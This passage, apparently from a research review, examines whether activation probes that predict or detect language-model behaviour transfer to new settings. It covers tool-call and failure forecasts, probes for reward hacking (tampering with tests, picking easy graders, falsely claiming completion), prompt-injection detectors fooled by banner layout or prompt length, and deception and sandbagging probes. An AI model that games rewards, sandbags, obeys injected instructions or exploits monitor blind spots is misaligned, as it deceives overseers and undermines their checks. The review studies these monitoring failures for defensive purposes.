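Their test on held-out environments is only limited evidence that the probes work in new situations. The 15 environments fall into three categories of five. For each category, they trained a probe on three environments and scored it on all five, and found about the same trade-off between accuracy and tool calls as before. But three-fifths of the test tasks came from environments used to train the probe. If its accuracy fell by 10 points on the two new ones, the average would fall by only 4. The new environments also resemble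 the old ones. For example, one category consists of calculations, statistics, counting problems, matrices and prime numbers.

The appendix has a better test, which uses six sets of questions for agents that can search for answers. Sun and colleagues' main result on these, up to 56% fewer searches, uses probes trained on half of each dataset. But they also applied a probe trained on their own benchmark, without retraining it. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen3-4B.

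| Dataset | Probe from the tool benchmark | Probe trained on half the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bamboogle | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| MuSiQue | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The transferred probe averaged 0.74, well below its 0.948 on the original benchmark, but the retrained probes averaged only 0.77. Most of the drop therefore seems to be because the new questions are harder to rank. The comparison slightly favors the transferred probe, because the retrained ones had at most 250 examples to fit nearly 95,000 weights. Even so, the probe did transfer to new questions and a new tool, which fits the earlier finding that correctness probes trained on varied material carry over to other factual questions.

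### One probe on two benchmarks

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) did move a trained tool probe from one public benchmark to another. They work at the bank Barclays and want a monitor to warn of a mistaken tool call before the agent acts. Their probes read features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, few of them active at once. They trained the probes on Nemotron, a set of multi-step agent runs from Nvidia. The label for each step is whether the reference solution calls a tool there, so again the label isn't the model's own choice.

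On unseen Nemotron steps, the probes were 75.3% accurate for GPT-OSS-20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. On BFCL, without retraining, they agreed with the reference on 87.7% and 77.7% of steps. It would be surprising if they really worked better on the unfamiliar benchmark, and the rise can be explained by the mix of steps. About half the Nemotron steps need a tool. Tatsat and Shater's figures for GPT-OSS-20B's own behaviour imply a much higher share on BFCL. The model missed 10.8% of the calls it needed to make, made a call on 56.3% of the steps that needed none, and was wrong on 16.4% of steps overall. If t is the share of steps that need a tool,

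0.108t + 0.563(1 − t) = 0.164

which gives t = 0.877. Gemma's error rates give nearly the same answer. A probe that reported a need for a tool at every step would therefore have agreed with the reference about 87.7% of the time, exactly as the GPT-OSS-20B probe did. The Gemma probe did about 10 points worse than that. The probes may still rank steps usefully, and Tatsat and Shater do say that the thresholds need recalibrating on new data. But these agreement figures give no reason to think that the probes transferred.

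The study also allows a rough check of whether the probe follows the situation or the model's decision. On unseen Nemotron tasks, GPT-OSS-20B failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one. The probe signalled a need on about 75% of the steps where it failed to do so, close to the 74% for all steps that needed a tool in the ordinary held-out test. This would help someone looking for missed calls, but as a forecast of the model's action, the signal would have been wrong on about three-quarters of them.

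### A tool-call direction in long conversations

Researchers can also use steering to test transfer. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) made pairs of coding prompts that differ in one verb. For example, Qwen3-8B calls a tool when asked to "write" a function but replies in ordinary text when asked to "discuss" one. Gong and colleagues measured the difference in activations within each pair, at layer 24 and the last token of the prompt, and averaged it over 300 pairs to get what they call a tool-call vector.

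They then used the vector in customer-service conversations from the τ²-Bench benchmark. The prompts had about 5,400 to 15,700 tokens and offered 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the vector prevented 36.7% of the tool calls the model would otherwise have made. Adding it produced a call on 70.0% of the turns where the model would otherwise have replied in text. Random vectors of the same length changed 1.5% and 0% of these decisions, respectively. Across the seven models they tested, the average of the two rates ranged from 48% to 85%.

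This is strong evidence that a direction found in short coding prompts still affects decisions in long conversations on another subject. It does not show how well the direction would forecast those decisions. A large enough push along the direction can change an action whatever else the prompt contains, but a forecast has to distinguish the model's natural leaning from everything else that varies along the same direction. Bajwa and Poesio's best classifiers were often poor at steering, so success at prediction does not guarantee success at steering, or the reverse.

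Gong and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B without reasoning. In that mode, the first token after the prompt is either ordinary text or a marker that opens a tool call. A probe at the end of the prompt would only have to forecast one token ahead, whereas the probes of Esakkiraja and colleagues had to forecast a decision made at the end of the reasoning.

Another of their experiments shows how much a model's action can depend on the instructions that accompany a request. With the full set of instructions and a neutral coding request, the average probability of a tool call was 0.85. It fell almost to zero when they removed the template showing how to format a call, and rose to 1 when they kept the template and removed the other instructions. The same model could therefore respond differently to the same request in two products with different instructions. A probe trained in one product would have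 to detect the effect of the other's instructions, or its forecasts there would be systematically too high or too low.

### Failure several steps ahead

Longer tasks allow forecasts beyond the next action. *Goal-Drift Probes* uses ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, to test whether linear probes can predict whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct will fail. The table gives the main results as AUC, the same measure as AUROC.

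| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Three steps before failure | 0.989 |
| Types of task left out of training | 0.99 on average |
| Two new collections of runs with different random seeds | 0.88–0.91 |
| A separate set of ALFWorld tasks | 0.88–0.90 |
| The method repeated on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.97–0.98 |

The probes did better on new types of household task (0.99) than on new random seeds (about 0.9), even though a new task type should be the bigger change. One explanation is that the left-out types came from the same collection of runs as the training data, and the probes learned something peculiar to that collection. The score of about 0.9 is therefore a better estimate of how well such a probe would do on fresh runs. That is still high, but every test took place within ALFWorld, so the results don't show whether the probe would work for an agent that browses the web or writes code.

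Failed runs may also be longer, because an agent that can't finish tends to continue until it runs out of steps. To check whether this explained the probes' performance, *Goal-Drift Probes* removed all the information in the activations that a linear probe could use to predict the step number. The AUC stayed at 0.939 or above at every layer, so run length can't be the main explanation. The probes also far outperformed a baseline that used the agent's behaviour.

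It is less clear that the probes detect goal drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time. The three-step forecast in *Goal-Drift Probes* predicts failure, and an agent can fail while pursuing the right goal, for instance by searching the wrong rooms for an object. The directions for different kinds of failure were similar, with cosine similarities of at least 0.79, which suggests a general signal that the run is going badly. Such a signal might transfer better than one for drift, but it would be less useful for identifying what had gone wrong.

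A live monitor would also have a harder task than the one these scores measure. Researchers can pick out the moment three steps before a failure only because they know when the failure happened. A monitor has to score every step as it comes, so it has many more chances to raise a false alarm. If each step of a successful 30-step run had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 26% of such runs would have at least one.

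### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what it was meant to require, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) started with a score trained to distinguish the activations of models fine-tuned on reward hacking from those of models fine-tuned on harmless data. They then put the models in a version of ALFWorld with extra actions, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that the task was complete, and used the score to forecast the next action.

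| Information used, for Qwen | AUROC, any bad action | AUROC, explicit exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-hacking score | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| Score and uncertainty about the next token | | 0.744 |
| All internal signals and the context | 0.667 | 0.756 |

The score was a poor predictor of bad actions in general, many of which are just invalid or unhelpful moves. Uncertainty about the next token, used alone, predicted them better (0.601). The score was much more useful for predicting explicit exploits, though these made up only about 2.5% of steps. Flagging the 20% of steps with the highest risk would catch 68% of the exploits, but only about one flag in twelve would be followed by an exploit.

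The score transferred from written text to actions, but the forecast as a whole did not have to transfer, because Wilhelm and Kao used data from the agent environment to learn how much weight to give each signal. They then tested the forecast on other episodes in the same environment. Anyone using it in a new environment would have to relearn those weights or hope they still applied.

Their results also suggest that the score is a better guide to what kind of model is running than to what it will do next. The Qwen model fine-tuned entirely on reward hacking had the highest average score, but a model fine-tuned on a half-and-half mixture exploited the environment much more often. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that a high score shows a general disposition, which leads to an exploit only in some circumstances. For instance, an agent can't choose an easy grader if the environment doesn't have one.

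Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports more positive results. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs by three large open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agent benchmarks. It says its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when they read the agent's chain of thought. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in probes that work.

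The way Goodfire found the underlying signal gives some support to this. The signal is a difference-of-means direction from simple, artificial coding examples, yet one of the internet texts that activated it most strongly is about processors designed to do well on speed tests. The direction seems to represent something like gaming a measure, whatever the subject.

But the text about processors only describes gaming, so a direction that responds to it may also respond when an agent reads about cheating, or considers cheating and decides against it. Goodfire's examples of reward hacking include agents reasoning about hidden tests and recognising that they are in an evaluation, and both could happen in an honest run. The cases that readers of the chain of thought missed suggest that the probes detect more than obvious talk of cheating. A more direct test would use honest agents whose work is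 full of such talk, such as an agent asked to repair a faulty test suite. Because agents hacked in up to 96% of runs, a monitor that flagged every run could be right most of the time, so the false-alarm rate on honest runs matters more than overall accuracy.

### The banner and the attack

Agents read a lot of text that their users didn't write, and an attacker can hide instructions in it, which is known as prompt injection. A probe that could detect when an agent was about to obey such instructions would be very useful, and some published scores look good enough to suggest that one exists.

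In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) show how misleading these scores can be. They replayed recorded web-browsing sessions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots and text. In one step of each session, they placed a banner with a malicious instruction over the page. A linear probe distinguished these steps from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.998. They then changed the banner's content but kept its position, font and colour, and scored the new screenshots with the same probe.

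| What was on the banner | AUC against ordinary pages | AUC for ranking the malicious banner higher |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | |
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| No text, only a coloured rectangle | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe detected gibberish as easily as it detected the attack, and it couldn't tell the two apart. It was mainly responding to a banner with writing on it. The 0.718 for harmless instructions is consistent with some sensitivity to meaning, but it comes from 20 test sessions and only five harmless sentences. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* is a shorter account of the same case.

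The probe also failed to transfer to banners when Li and colleagues trained it on attacks hidden in the page's underlying text and in tool outputs, with an AUC on banners of 0.512. Even on those text attacks, a classifier that used four simple numbers did better. One of the numbers was how much longer the prompt was than the version without the attack. Because adding an attack always made the prompt longer, the classifier scored 1.000, while the probes trained on each kind of text attack scored 0.705 and 0.771.

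None of this could have shown whether the agent was about to obey an attack, because the label records only whether an attack was present. The replay also replaced each of the model's actions with the recorded one before the next step, so an attack could never change what happened later in the session. Only about 0.5% of the model's outputs were valid actions.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) found the same problem in six text-only agents that handled simulated banking, office work, Slack messages and travel bookings. In the usual test, a probe has to distinguish moments when the agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same attacked runs. Standard probes had AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on this test in familiar applications. A classifier without access to the model, which used only the position in the conversation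 and the lengths of the texts, scored 0.96 to 0.98. It still scored 0.91 to 0.96 in applications absent from its training data.

That last result shows that a probe can pass a transfer test by relying on a shortcut. In all four applications, injections arrive at predictable moments and usually add text. An application left out of training has different tools and a different subject, but it shares these cues, so the shortcut still works.

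Kale and Vishwanath removed the cue by comparing each attack with the same moment in a run without one. The standard probes still usually scored the attack higher (median AUROC 0.87 in familiar applications and 0.90 in new ones), so they had learned something about the injections themselves. But at the default threshold, they also flagged 80% of the moments without an attack in familiar applications and 70% in new ones. They also flagged most harmless instructions, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

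Even a perfect injection detector would be a poor predictor of what the agent does. With the style of attack used in these comparisons, the agents carried out the attacker's task in only 9 to 30% of runs, so treating each detection as a prediction that the agent will obey would be wrong at least 70% of the time. To predict the action, a probe would need training examples that label injections the agent reads and ignores differently from those it obeys. Kale and Vishwanath had the more modest aim of reducing false alarms, and added attack-free moments and harmless look-alikes to the training data. This removed most of the false alarms, even in new applications, but in those applications the probes also missed more of the attacks written as plain text.

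## Changing the training data

If a cue correlates with the label in the training data, researchers can add examples where it doesn't, as Kale and Vishwanath did with their harmless look-alikes. This makes the cue less useful to the probe. The method requires no change to the probe or the model, but researchers have to know which examples to add and be able to get them.

### Weakening a cue

In the two-number example near the start, where the cue was the word "urgent", the cue always equalled the choice in training. Suppose it now equals the choice in only a share q of the training cases, and let a be the size of the cue's effect on the activation relative to the choice's (a was 2 in the example). A difference-of-means probe then has the direction

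w = (2, 2a(2q − 1))

At q = 0.5 the second weight is zero, as before, but getting only part of the way there may not help much. If the cue is reversed in the new setting, the probe ranks cases correctly only when

2q − 1 < 1/a²

With a = 2, q has to be below 0.625. If counterexamples made up a quarter of the data, the probe would still rank every pair backwards. Logistic regression can do better with few counterexamples, because the choice alone separates all the training cases and each mistake on a counterexample reduces the weight on the cue. A strong penalty on large weights limits this effect.

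More examples from the same source make the direction less noisy but do not change q. More datasets can help if a cue that favours one choice in one dataset favours the other choice, or neither, in the next. Harder examples, such as an innocent question containing the word "kill", are counterexamples to a cue that someone has already noticed. Broader coverage adds kinds of cases that may depend on a signal the probe did not need before, which can matter even if the original data had no misleading cue.

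Matched pairs, such as a good and a bad reply to the same request, set q to 0.5 for everything the two examples share, so the topic of the request, for instance, can't help the probe. But anything that differs between the two examples becomes a perfect cue, as the instruction may have in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' pairs.

Pairs are also harder to make for forecasts. Activations from before generation are the same on every run of a prompt, so two runs with different outcomes would give the probe identical inputs with opposite labels. Researchers need slightly different prompts that lead to different choices, like the "write" and "discuss" requests of Gong and colleagues, but the probe may then learn to detect the change in wording rather than the coming choice.

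### More datasets

Liu and colleagues ran an early test of whether more varied training data helps truth probes, using LLaMA2-7b-chat. They first trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, a popular test of truthfulness, and then on 41 datasets from 14 types of task. They tested both on eight datasets from three other types of task: answering questions from memory, summarising and completing sentences. The last two rows of the table show results after adding training data closer to the test data. Guessing would score 50%.

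| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets, none from the tested type of task | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Also other datasets of the tested type | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| Also examples from the tested dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% |

The first pair of probes were 82% and 77% accurate on unseen TruthfulQA questions. Training on many datasets helped, although asking the model whether an answer was correct already gave 65% accuracy on the eight test datasets.

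Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added types of task, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so 410 examples spread across the datasets could replace up to 32,800. The method probably needs more than 410 labelled examples, though, because it uses another 100 validation examples from each dataset to choose which parts of the model to read.

Some of the accuracy may come from probes recognising GPT-4's writing style, a cue that varying the training data didn't remove. When a dataset had only correct answers, Liu and colleagues usually had GPT-4 write convincing false ones. A probe that learned to link GPT-4's style with false answers could also do well on new datasets built the same way. The two summarisation datasets give some reason to suspect this, because they account for more than half of the logistic probe's gain in the last row of the table. On one of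 them, its accuracy rose from 66% to 90%.

*Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) adds that Liu and colleagues haven't verified that their direction affects the model's behaviour, and that collecting so many datasets takes a lot of resources. Liu and colleagues' probes also judged answers from people or other models. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) is closer to a choice probe, because it tries to detect an image-reading model's own mistakes. Its best probe averaged 0.636 accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, and 0.675 when trained on the most comprehensive one. That was only slightly better than asking the model several times and checking whether the answers agreed.

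Adding datasets can also give probes new cues to rely on, such as which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes for malicious prompts on 18 datasets, of which six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A probe can label prompts from those eleven correctly just by recognising the dataset, and a linear classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations 89% of the time. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when every dataset appeared in both training and test, and 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn. On three other models, the AUROC fell by between 0.08 and 0.165.

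Fomin tried weighting the two classes equally and reweighting the examples in other ways, but neither closed the gap. Equal weights couldn't have removed the cue, because every prompt from an all-malicious dataset still has the same label. Single-class datasets are only part of the problem, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on the mixed datasets, excluding one that was 95% malicious.

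*Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated the test on the same model with 29 datasets. Its best probe design averaged 0.918 on left-out datasets, compared with 0.998 on familiar ones. The two studies left out different datasets, so the comparison is rough, but adding eleven datasets doesn't seem to have closed the gap. Accuracy depended much more on which dataset was left out than on the probe's design.

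These results show that testing a pooled probe only on the sources it was trained on can hide failures on new ones. In Fomin's study, the detector would have looked nearly perfect on that kind of test, but it missed 57% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench when that dataset was left out of training. It is also unclear whether the probes that Datta and colleagues trained on all their reasoning tasks, or the joint truth probes described earlier, would work on new sources.

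### How many examples of each kind

Liu and colleagues' result suggests spending effort on variety rather than quantity. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) asked when that advice holds. The study covers three targets: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each target has four to six test datasets, and Checkervarty treats each dataset as one kind of case. For instruction-following, the kinds of case include refusing a harmless request and contradicting a document the user supplied.

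Four language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty varied the number of conversations from 10 to 590, the detail in the prompt that requested them, and the model being probed, then fitted a curve to the AUROC on each test dataset:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

In this formula, n is the number of training examples, L is where the curve starts, U is the level it approaches and k is its steepness. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples that gives half the total improvement, because the denominator equals 2 when n = m. The median half-gain size was 22 examples for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction following.

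This difference has two possible causes. Each kind of instruction failure might be hard for a probe to learn, or training on one kind might help little with the others. Checkervarty calls the first cause difficulty and measures it by the half-gain size when all the training examples are of the tested kind. The second cause is poor coverage. To separate the two, Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of failure, on all kinds mixed, and on all kinds except the tested one.

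| Median result with generated training data | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, tested kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Mixed examples needed to match one of the tested kind | About 1 | About 2 | About 5 |
| Share of the improvement left without the tested kind | 95% | 90% | About two-thirds |
| AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on the others | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

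In this experiment, instruction probes needed about ten times as many mixed examples as the other probes. Difficulty accounts for a factor of about 1.6. Coverage accounts for the remaining factor of 6, or 79% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. With real conversations instead of generated ones, coverage accounts for 66% of the gap. Instruction following has six kinds while the other targets have four, but even if examples of one kind didn't help with any other, this difference would explain only a factor of 1.5.

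Checkervarty offers a rule for planning a dataset. If there are K kinds and a probe trained on one scores an average AUROC of T on the others, the number of mixed examples that match one example of the right kind is roughly

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

This rule gives 1 when transfer is perfect and K when it is at chance. For real instruction data, K = 6 and T = 0.59, so the rule gives 5.1, and the measured median was 4.7. Across the test datasets, the rule was usually within a factor of two. With only three targets, it's hard to say how far the results extend.

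The value of T for real instruction data matters more for new situations than the total number of examples. A probe that has learned to recognise one way of failing to follow instructions is barely better than chance at recognising the others. Someone who can list the kinds of failure in advance can collect a few dozen examples of each, but the list is unlikely to include every way a model might fail.

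More data of the wrong kind can make a probe worse. In one condition, Checkervarty gave the writing model only a definition and one example, with no description of the test. Instruction probes trained on conversations by Llama 3.3 70B averaged an AUROC of 0.78 with 80 examples and 0.71 with 590. When the prompt described the kinds of case in the test, the average with 590 examples was 0.88. Both results somewhat overstate how well the probes would work in an unfamiliar situation, because Checkervarty used labelled conversations from the same sources as the test to decide when to stop training.

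Training probes on harder examples helped modestly. Checkervarty had language models search over ten rounds for conversations that fooled the probe. Training on these conversations raised the average AUROC by 0.12 for instruction following, 0.05 for high-stakes situations and less than 0.01 for harmful replies. It never beat training on the best set of ordinary generated conversations.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, also found that more training data didn't make up for a missing kind of data. Their probes flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. On long answers, probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 AUROC lower than probes trained on long answers, however large the training set was. When tested on short answers, the probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05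 below those trained on short ones. Long answers contain many claims in varied contexts, so they may already include most of what a probe needs for short ones.

### Synthetic training, real tests

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to flag conversations where a mistake could cause serious harm. They used GPT-4o to write the training examples. When they asked for these directly, the examples relied too heavily on particular words, so they had GPT-4o invent varied situations first and then write messages about them in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also trained a word-counting classifier to find examples that could be identified by telltale words such as "trivial", and removed them.

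The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets, including chatbot conversations and medical notes. Five of the datasets contain natural text, and the sixth contains synthetic tool-use conversations. These probes transferred much better than Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes probes, though Bajwa and Poesio used a smaller model and a different test set.

The tests were easier than real use in one respect, because GPT-4o labeled both the training and test data, and McKenzie and colleagues dropped the cases it labeled ambiguous. At a threshold with 1% false alarms, the best probe still caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model they tried as a monitor.

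Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the same source as the test data noticeably improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed a prompted Llama 3.3 70B. The synthetic data remained useful even when 256 such examples were available. But the labels describe only the conversation, regardless of what the model does next. To predict the model's choices, a probe would need training examples in which equally serious conversations lead to different actions.

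The probes also made mistakes that the word filter was meant to prevent. One flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases like "minor wound" could lower the score even when the stakes were high. This kind of filter works on words that are much more common in one class of the training data than the other, so it can't remove a cue that a new setting creates, or one that depends on how several words combine.

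In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) study a case where developers know exactly which variation the training data lacks. Their probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares two probes of the same design, one of which was also trained on very long prompts.

| Test result | Without long prompts | With long prompts |
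|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 87.9% | 1.3% |
| False alarms on long harmless prompts | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 35.9% | 29.3% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 43.4% | 35.5% |

The added data almost eliminated the problem it was meant to solve but had much less effect on the others. Both probes had trained on attacks spread over several turns and still missed about a third of them, so training on a kind of case doesn't guarantee good results on it.

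Training with the long prompts cost 22 times as much, and a cheaper method might have achieved part of the improvement. The first probe missed most of the attacks in long prompts and never raised a false alarm on harmless ones, as would happen if length lowered every score. A separate threshold for long prompts would correct some of this problem, but Kramár and colleagues don't report AUROCs, which would show how much.

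### Text the model did not write

Researchers often train probes on replies that people or other models wrote, because the behaviour they want to detect is rare or hard to label. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this can worsen a probe's performance. Its probes detect statements that the material in the prompt doesn't support. For one training set, Llama-2-13b wrote replies and people marked the errors. For the other, the researchers planted errors by altering either a human-written reply or the facts it was supposed to match.

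The table reports F1, which combines the share of flagged replies that contain an error with the share of faulty replies that the probe flags. The last column shows the F1 for flagging replies at random, at the rate that gives the highest score.

| Task | Trained and tested on the model's errors | Trained and tested on planted errors | Planted errors to the model's errors | Guessing on the model's errors |
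|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Dialogue | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The probe for restaurant descriptions was almost perfect on planted errors but no better than guessing on the model's own errors. The two training sets were the same size for dialogue and restaurants, so a shortage of planted examples can't explain the drop in performance.

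When an error is planted, the model neither wrote the text nor made the mistake. Obeso and colleagues' results suggest that who wrote the text matters less than whether the mistake was natural. They trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on answers that Llama-3.1-8B wrote, including its spontaneous errors, and the probe's AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own answers. The result comes from one pair of models, and these probes also adjusted some of the model's own computation. But if it holds more widely, off-policy text is much less of a problem when another model produced the behaviour naturally than when someone wrote it deliberately.

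Checkervarty's experiments allow a rough comparison between training probes on generated text and training them on the wrong kind of example. Probes trained on real examples of the tested kind reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Generated examples of that kind gave 0.84 to 0.96, and adding more of them didn't close the gap. For instruction following, the target with the lowest figure, real examples of a different kind gave only 0.59. So for that target, generated examples of the right kind were much more useful than real examples of the wrong kind. The high-stakes probes lost much less from a change of kind, with an AUROC of 0.87 on real conversations, so the comparison depends on what the probe is meant to detect.

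A pre-generation probe doesn't need supplied replies, so its main risk is artificial prompts. For a probe that reads activations during a chain of thought, researchers could give the model someone else's reasoning and let it continue. The label would still be the model's own choice, but the activations would come from reasoning it might never produce by itself.

### Behaviours too rare to collect

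On-policy examples of a behaviour are easy to collect when the model does it often. McKenzie and colleagues used 32 extra examples, 16 of which were high-stakes. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, researchers would need about 160,000 runs to find 16 cases, and a reliable way to recognise them. If examples of one kind of behaviour don't help the probe detect other kinds, they would need that many runs again for each additional kind.

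The usual alternative is to provoke the behaviour with a prompt or further training, but the probe can then predict the label from the provocation alone, as with many lie probes. Researchers can avoid this by including provoked runs in which the model did not show the behaviour, so that both classes contain the same pressure. The probe must then predict what the model will do under pressure, which is a narrower task and closer to the real one. It may still fail when the behaviour arises for another reason, as with Cooney and colleagues' models that hid a belief from the user.

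Provoked examples can't show whether the probe works on natural ones. Testing that requires natural cases, and there are usually too few of them if the behaviour was too rare to train on. Even if a probe detected all of the first five natural cases found, the 95% interval for its true detection rate would run from about 48% to 100%.

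## Changing the probe, its features or its readout

When better training data isn't available, researchers can change what the probe reads, how it combines the activations of different tokens, or what it predicts. Most of the evidence that these changes help comes from probes that detect something in existing text, so it is partly guesswork how well the changes would work for probes that forecast a choice.

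### Keeping a few components

A probe can't rely on a cue that has been removed from its input. Yoo and Skapars tried to remove such cues from the input of their role-play deception probe, using principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the training activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They kept the first 100 components and looked for a smaller set on which a probe trained on role-play would also work elsewhere.

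A greedy search chose the 8 to 15 components described earlier. Starting with no components, it tries adding each one in turn, training a probe on the role-play data each time, and keeps the component that most improves AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset. Yoo and Skapars scored the result on other examples from that dataset and describe it as an upper bound, since the search needs labels from the new dataset.

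Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that needs no new labels. For each component, a language model read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the difference, then rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 in each of two runs.

| Components used | AUROC, insider-trading reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
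|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen by a language model's ratings | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen by greedy search with new labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| First 100, with the probe trained on the new dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The ratings closed 78% of the gap between no selection and the greedy search on the insider-trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. On a third dataset, the original probe already did well enough that the choice of components made little difference.

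Simpler rules for choosing components did worse. Keeping only the components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily gave a probe that transferred about as badly as one using the full activations. Keeping only those that best separated honest from deceptive sandbagging replies gave a probe that was worse than chance on sandbagging. The weights still came from role-play, so this could happen if a component separates honest from deceptive replies in both datasets but in opposite directions.

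The ratings make some sense. One component that scored 6 contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, which could matter in many kinds of lie. But for two of the new datasets, the greedy search also chose a component that mainly contrasts talk of medical leave with talk of projects, which the language model rated 3. These results come from one model and one training dataset.

Selecting components can remove a cue only if the cue varies separately from the signal in the training data. In the example with the word "urgent", the cue always matches the choice, so the training activations all lie on one line. Selecting either component wouldn't help, because the first lies along that line and mixes the cue with the choice, as the original probe did, and the activations don't vary along the second.

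### Features that the model uses

Another approach is to read only the part of the activation that the model uses to produce its answer. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers were correct. They assumed that a model that solves a task systematically will get a new case right if the same mechanism is still working.

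In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Tom were working at the school. Tom decided to give a book to" and must supply the name that isn't repeated. Earlier research had found that models do this partly by computing whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues searched for a small part of the activation that holds this information. They tested it by copying its contents from one prompt's activation into another's and checking that the answer changed as expected.

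Their main method, counterfactual simulation, then works as follows:

1. Run the model on a new prompt, perhaps with Chinese names, and work out the position from the prompt or from the model's answer. Suppose it is "first".
2. Copy the part of the activation that holds the position into an ordinary prompt that the model answers correctly, such as one about Maria and John.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Maria", the first name.
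4. Repeat this with other ordinary prompts. The share of matching answers is the score.

A high score means that the new prompt produced a clear position that the model can use in other sentences. But if the position comes from the model's own answer, the check could miss cases where the model computes the wrong position just as clearly. If the position comes from the prompt instead, someone must already know how to solve the task.

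The other method, value probing, takes less compute. It trains a linear classifier to predict the position from the same part of the activation, and uses the probability of the more likely position as the forecast that the model will answer correctly. An activation halfway between "first" and "second" therefore suggests that the model will get the answer wrong.

The table gives the AUROC for four of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tested. They trained or calibrated every method on ordinary prompts.

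| Change to the prompts | Output probabilities | Probe on last prompt token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task with Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Whether a price is in a range, with a new currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Naming a city's country, with examples from only one country | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice with a distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |

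Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten changes. Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. However, the model has to answer the new prompt and then several others, so the method can check an answer but can't save computation by predicting it early.

Huang and colleagues' results also suggest an easier way to improve early forecasts. They trained ordinary correctness probes on the part of the activation that the mechanism uses. In the name, price and city tasks, that part comes before the end of the prompt. Over the six changes to those tasks, these probes averaged 0.81, compared with 0.70 for probes on the last prompt token. Value probing can also run before the answer, but its average over all ten changes was only about 0.03 higher than that of the last-token probes.

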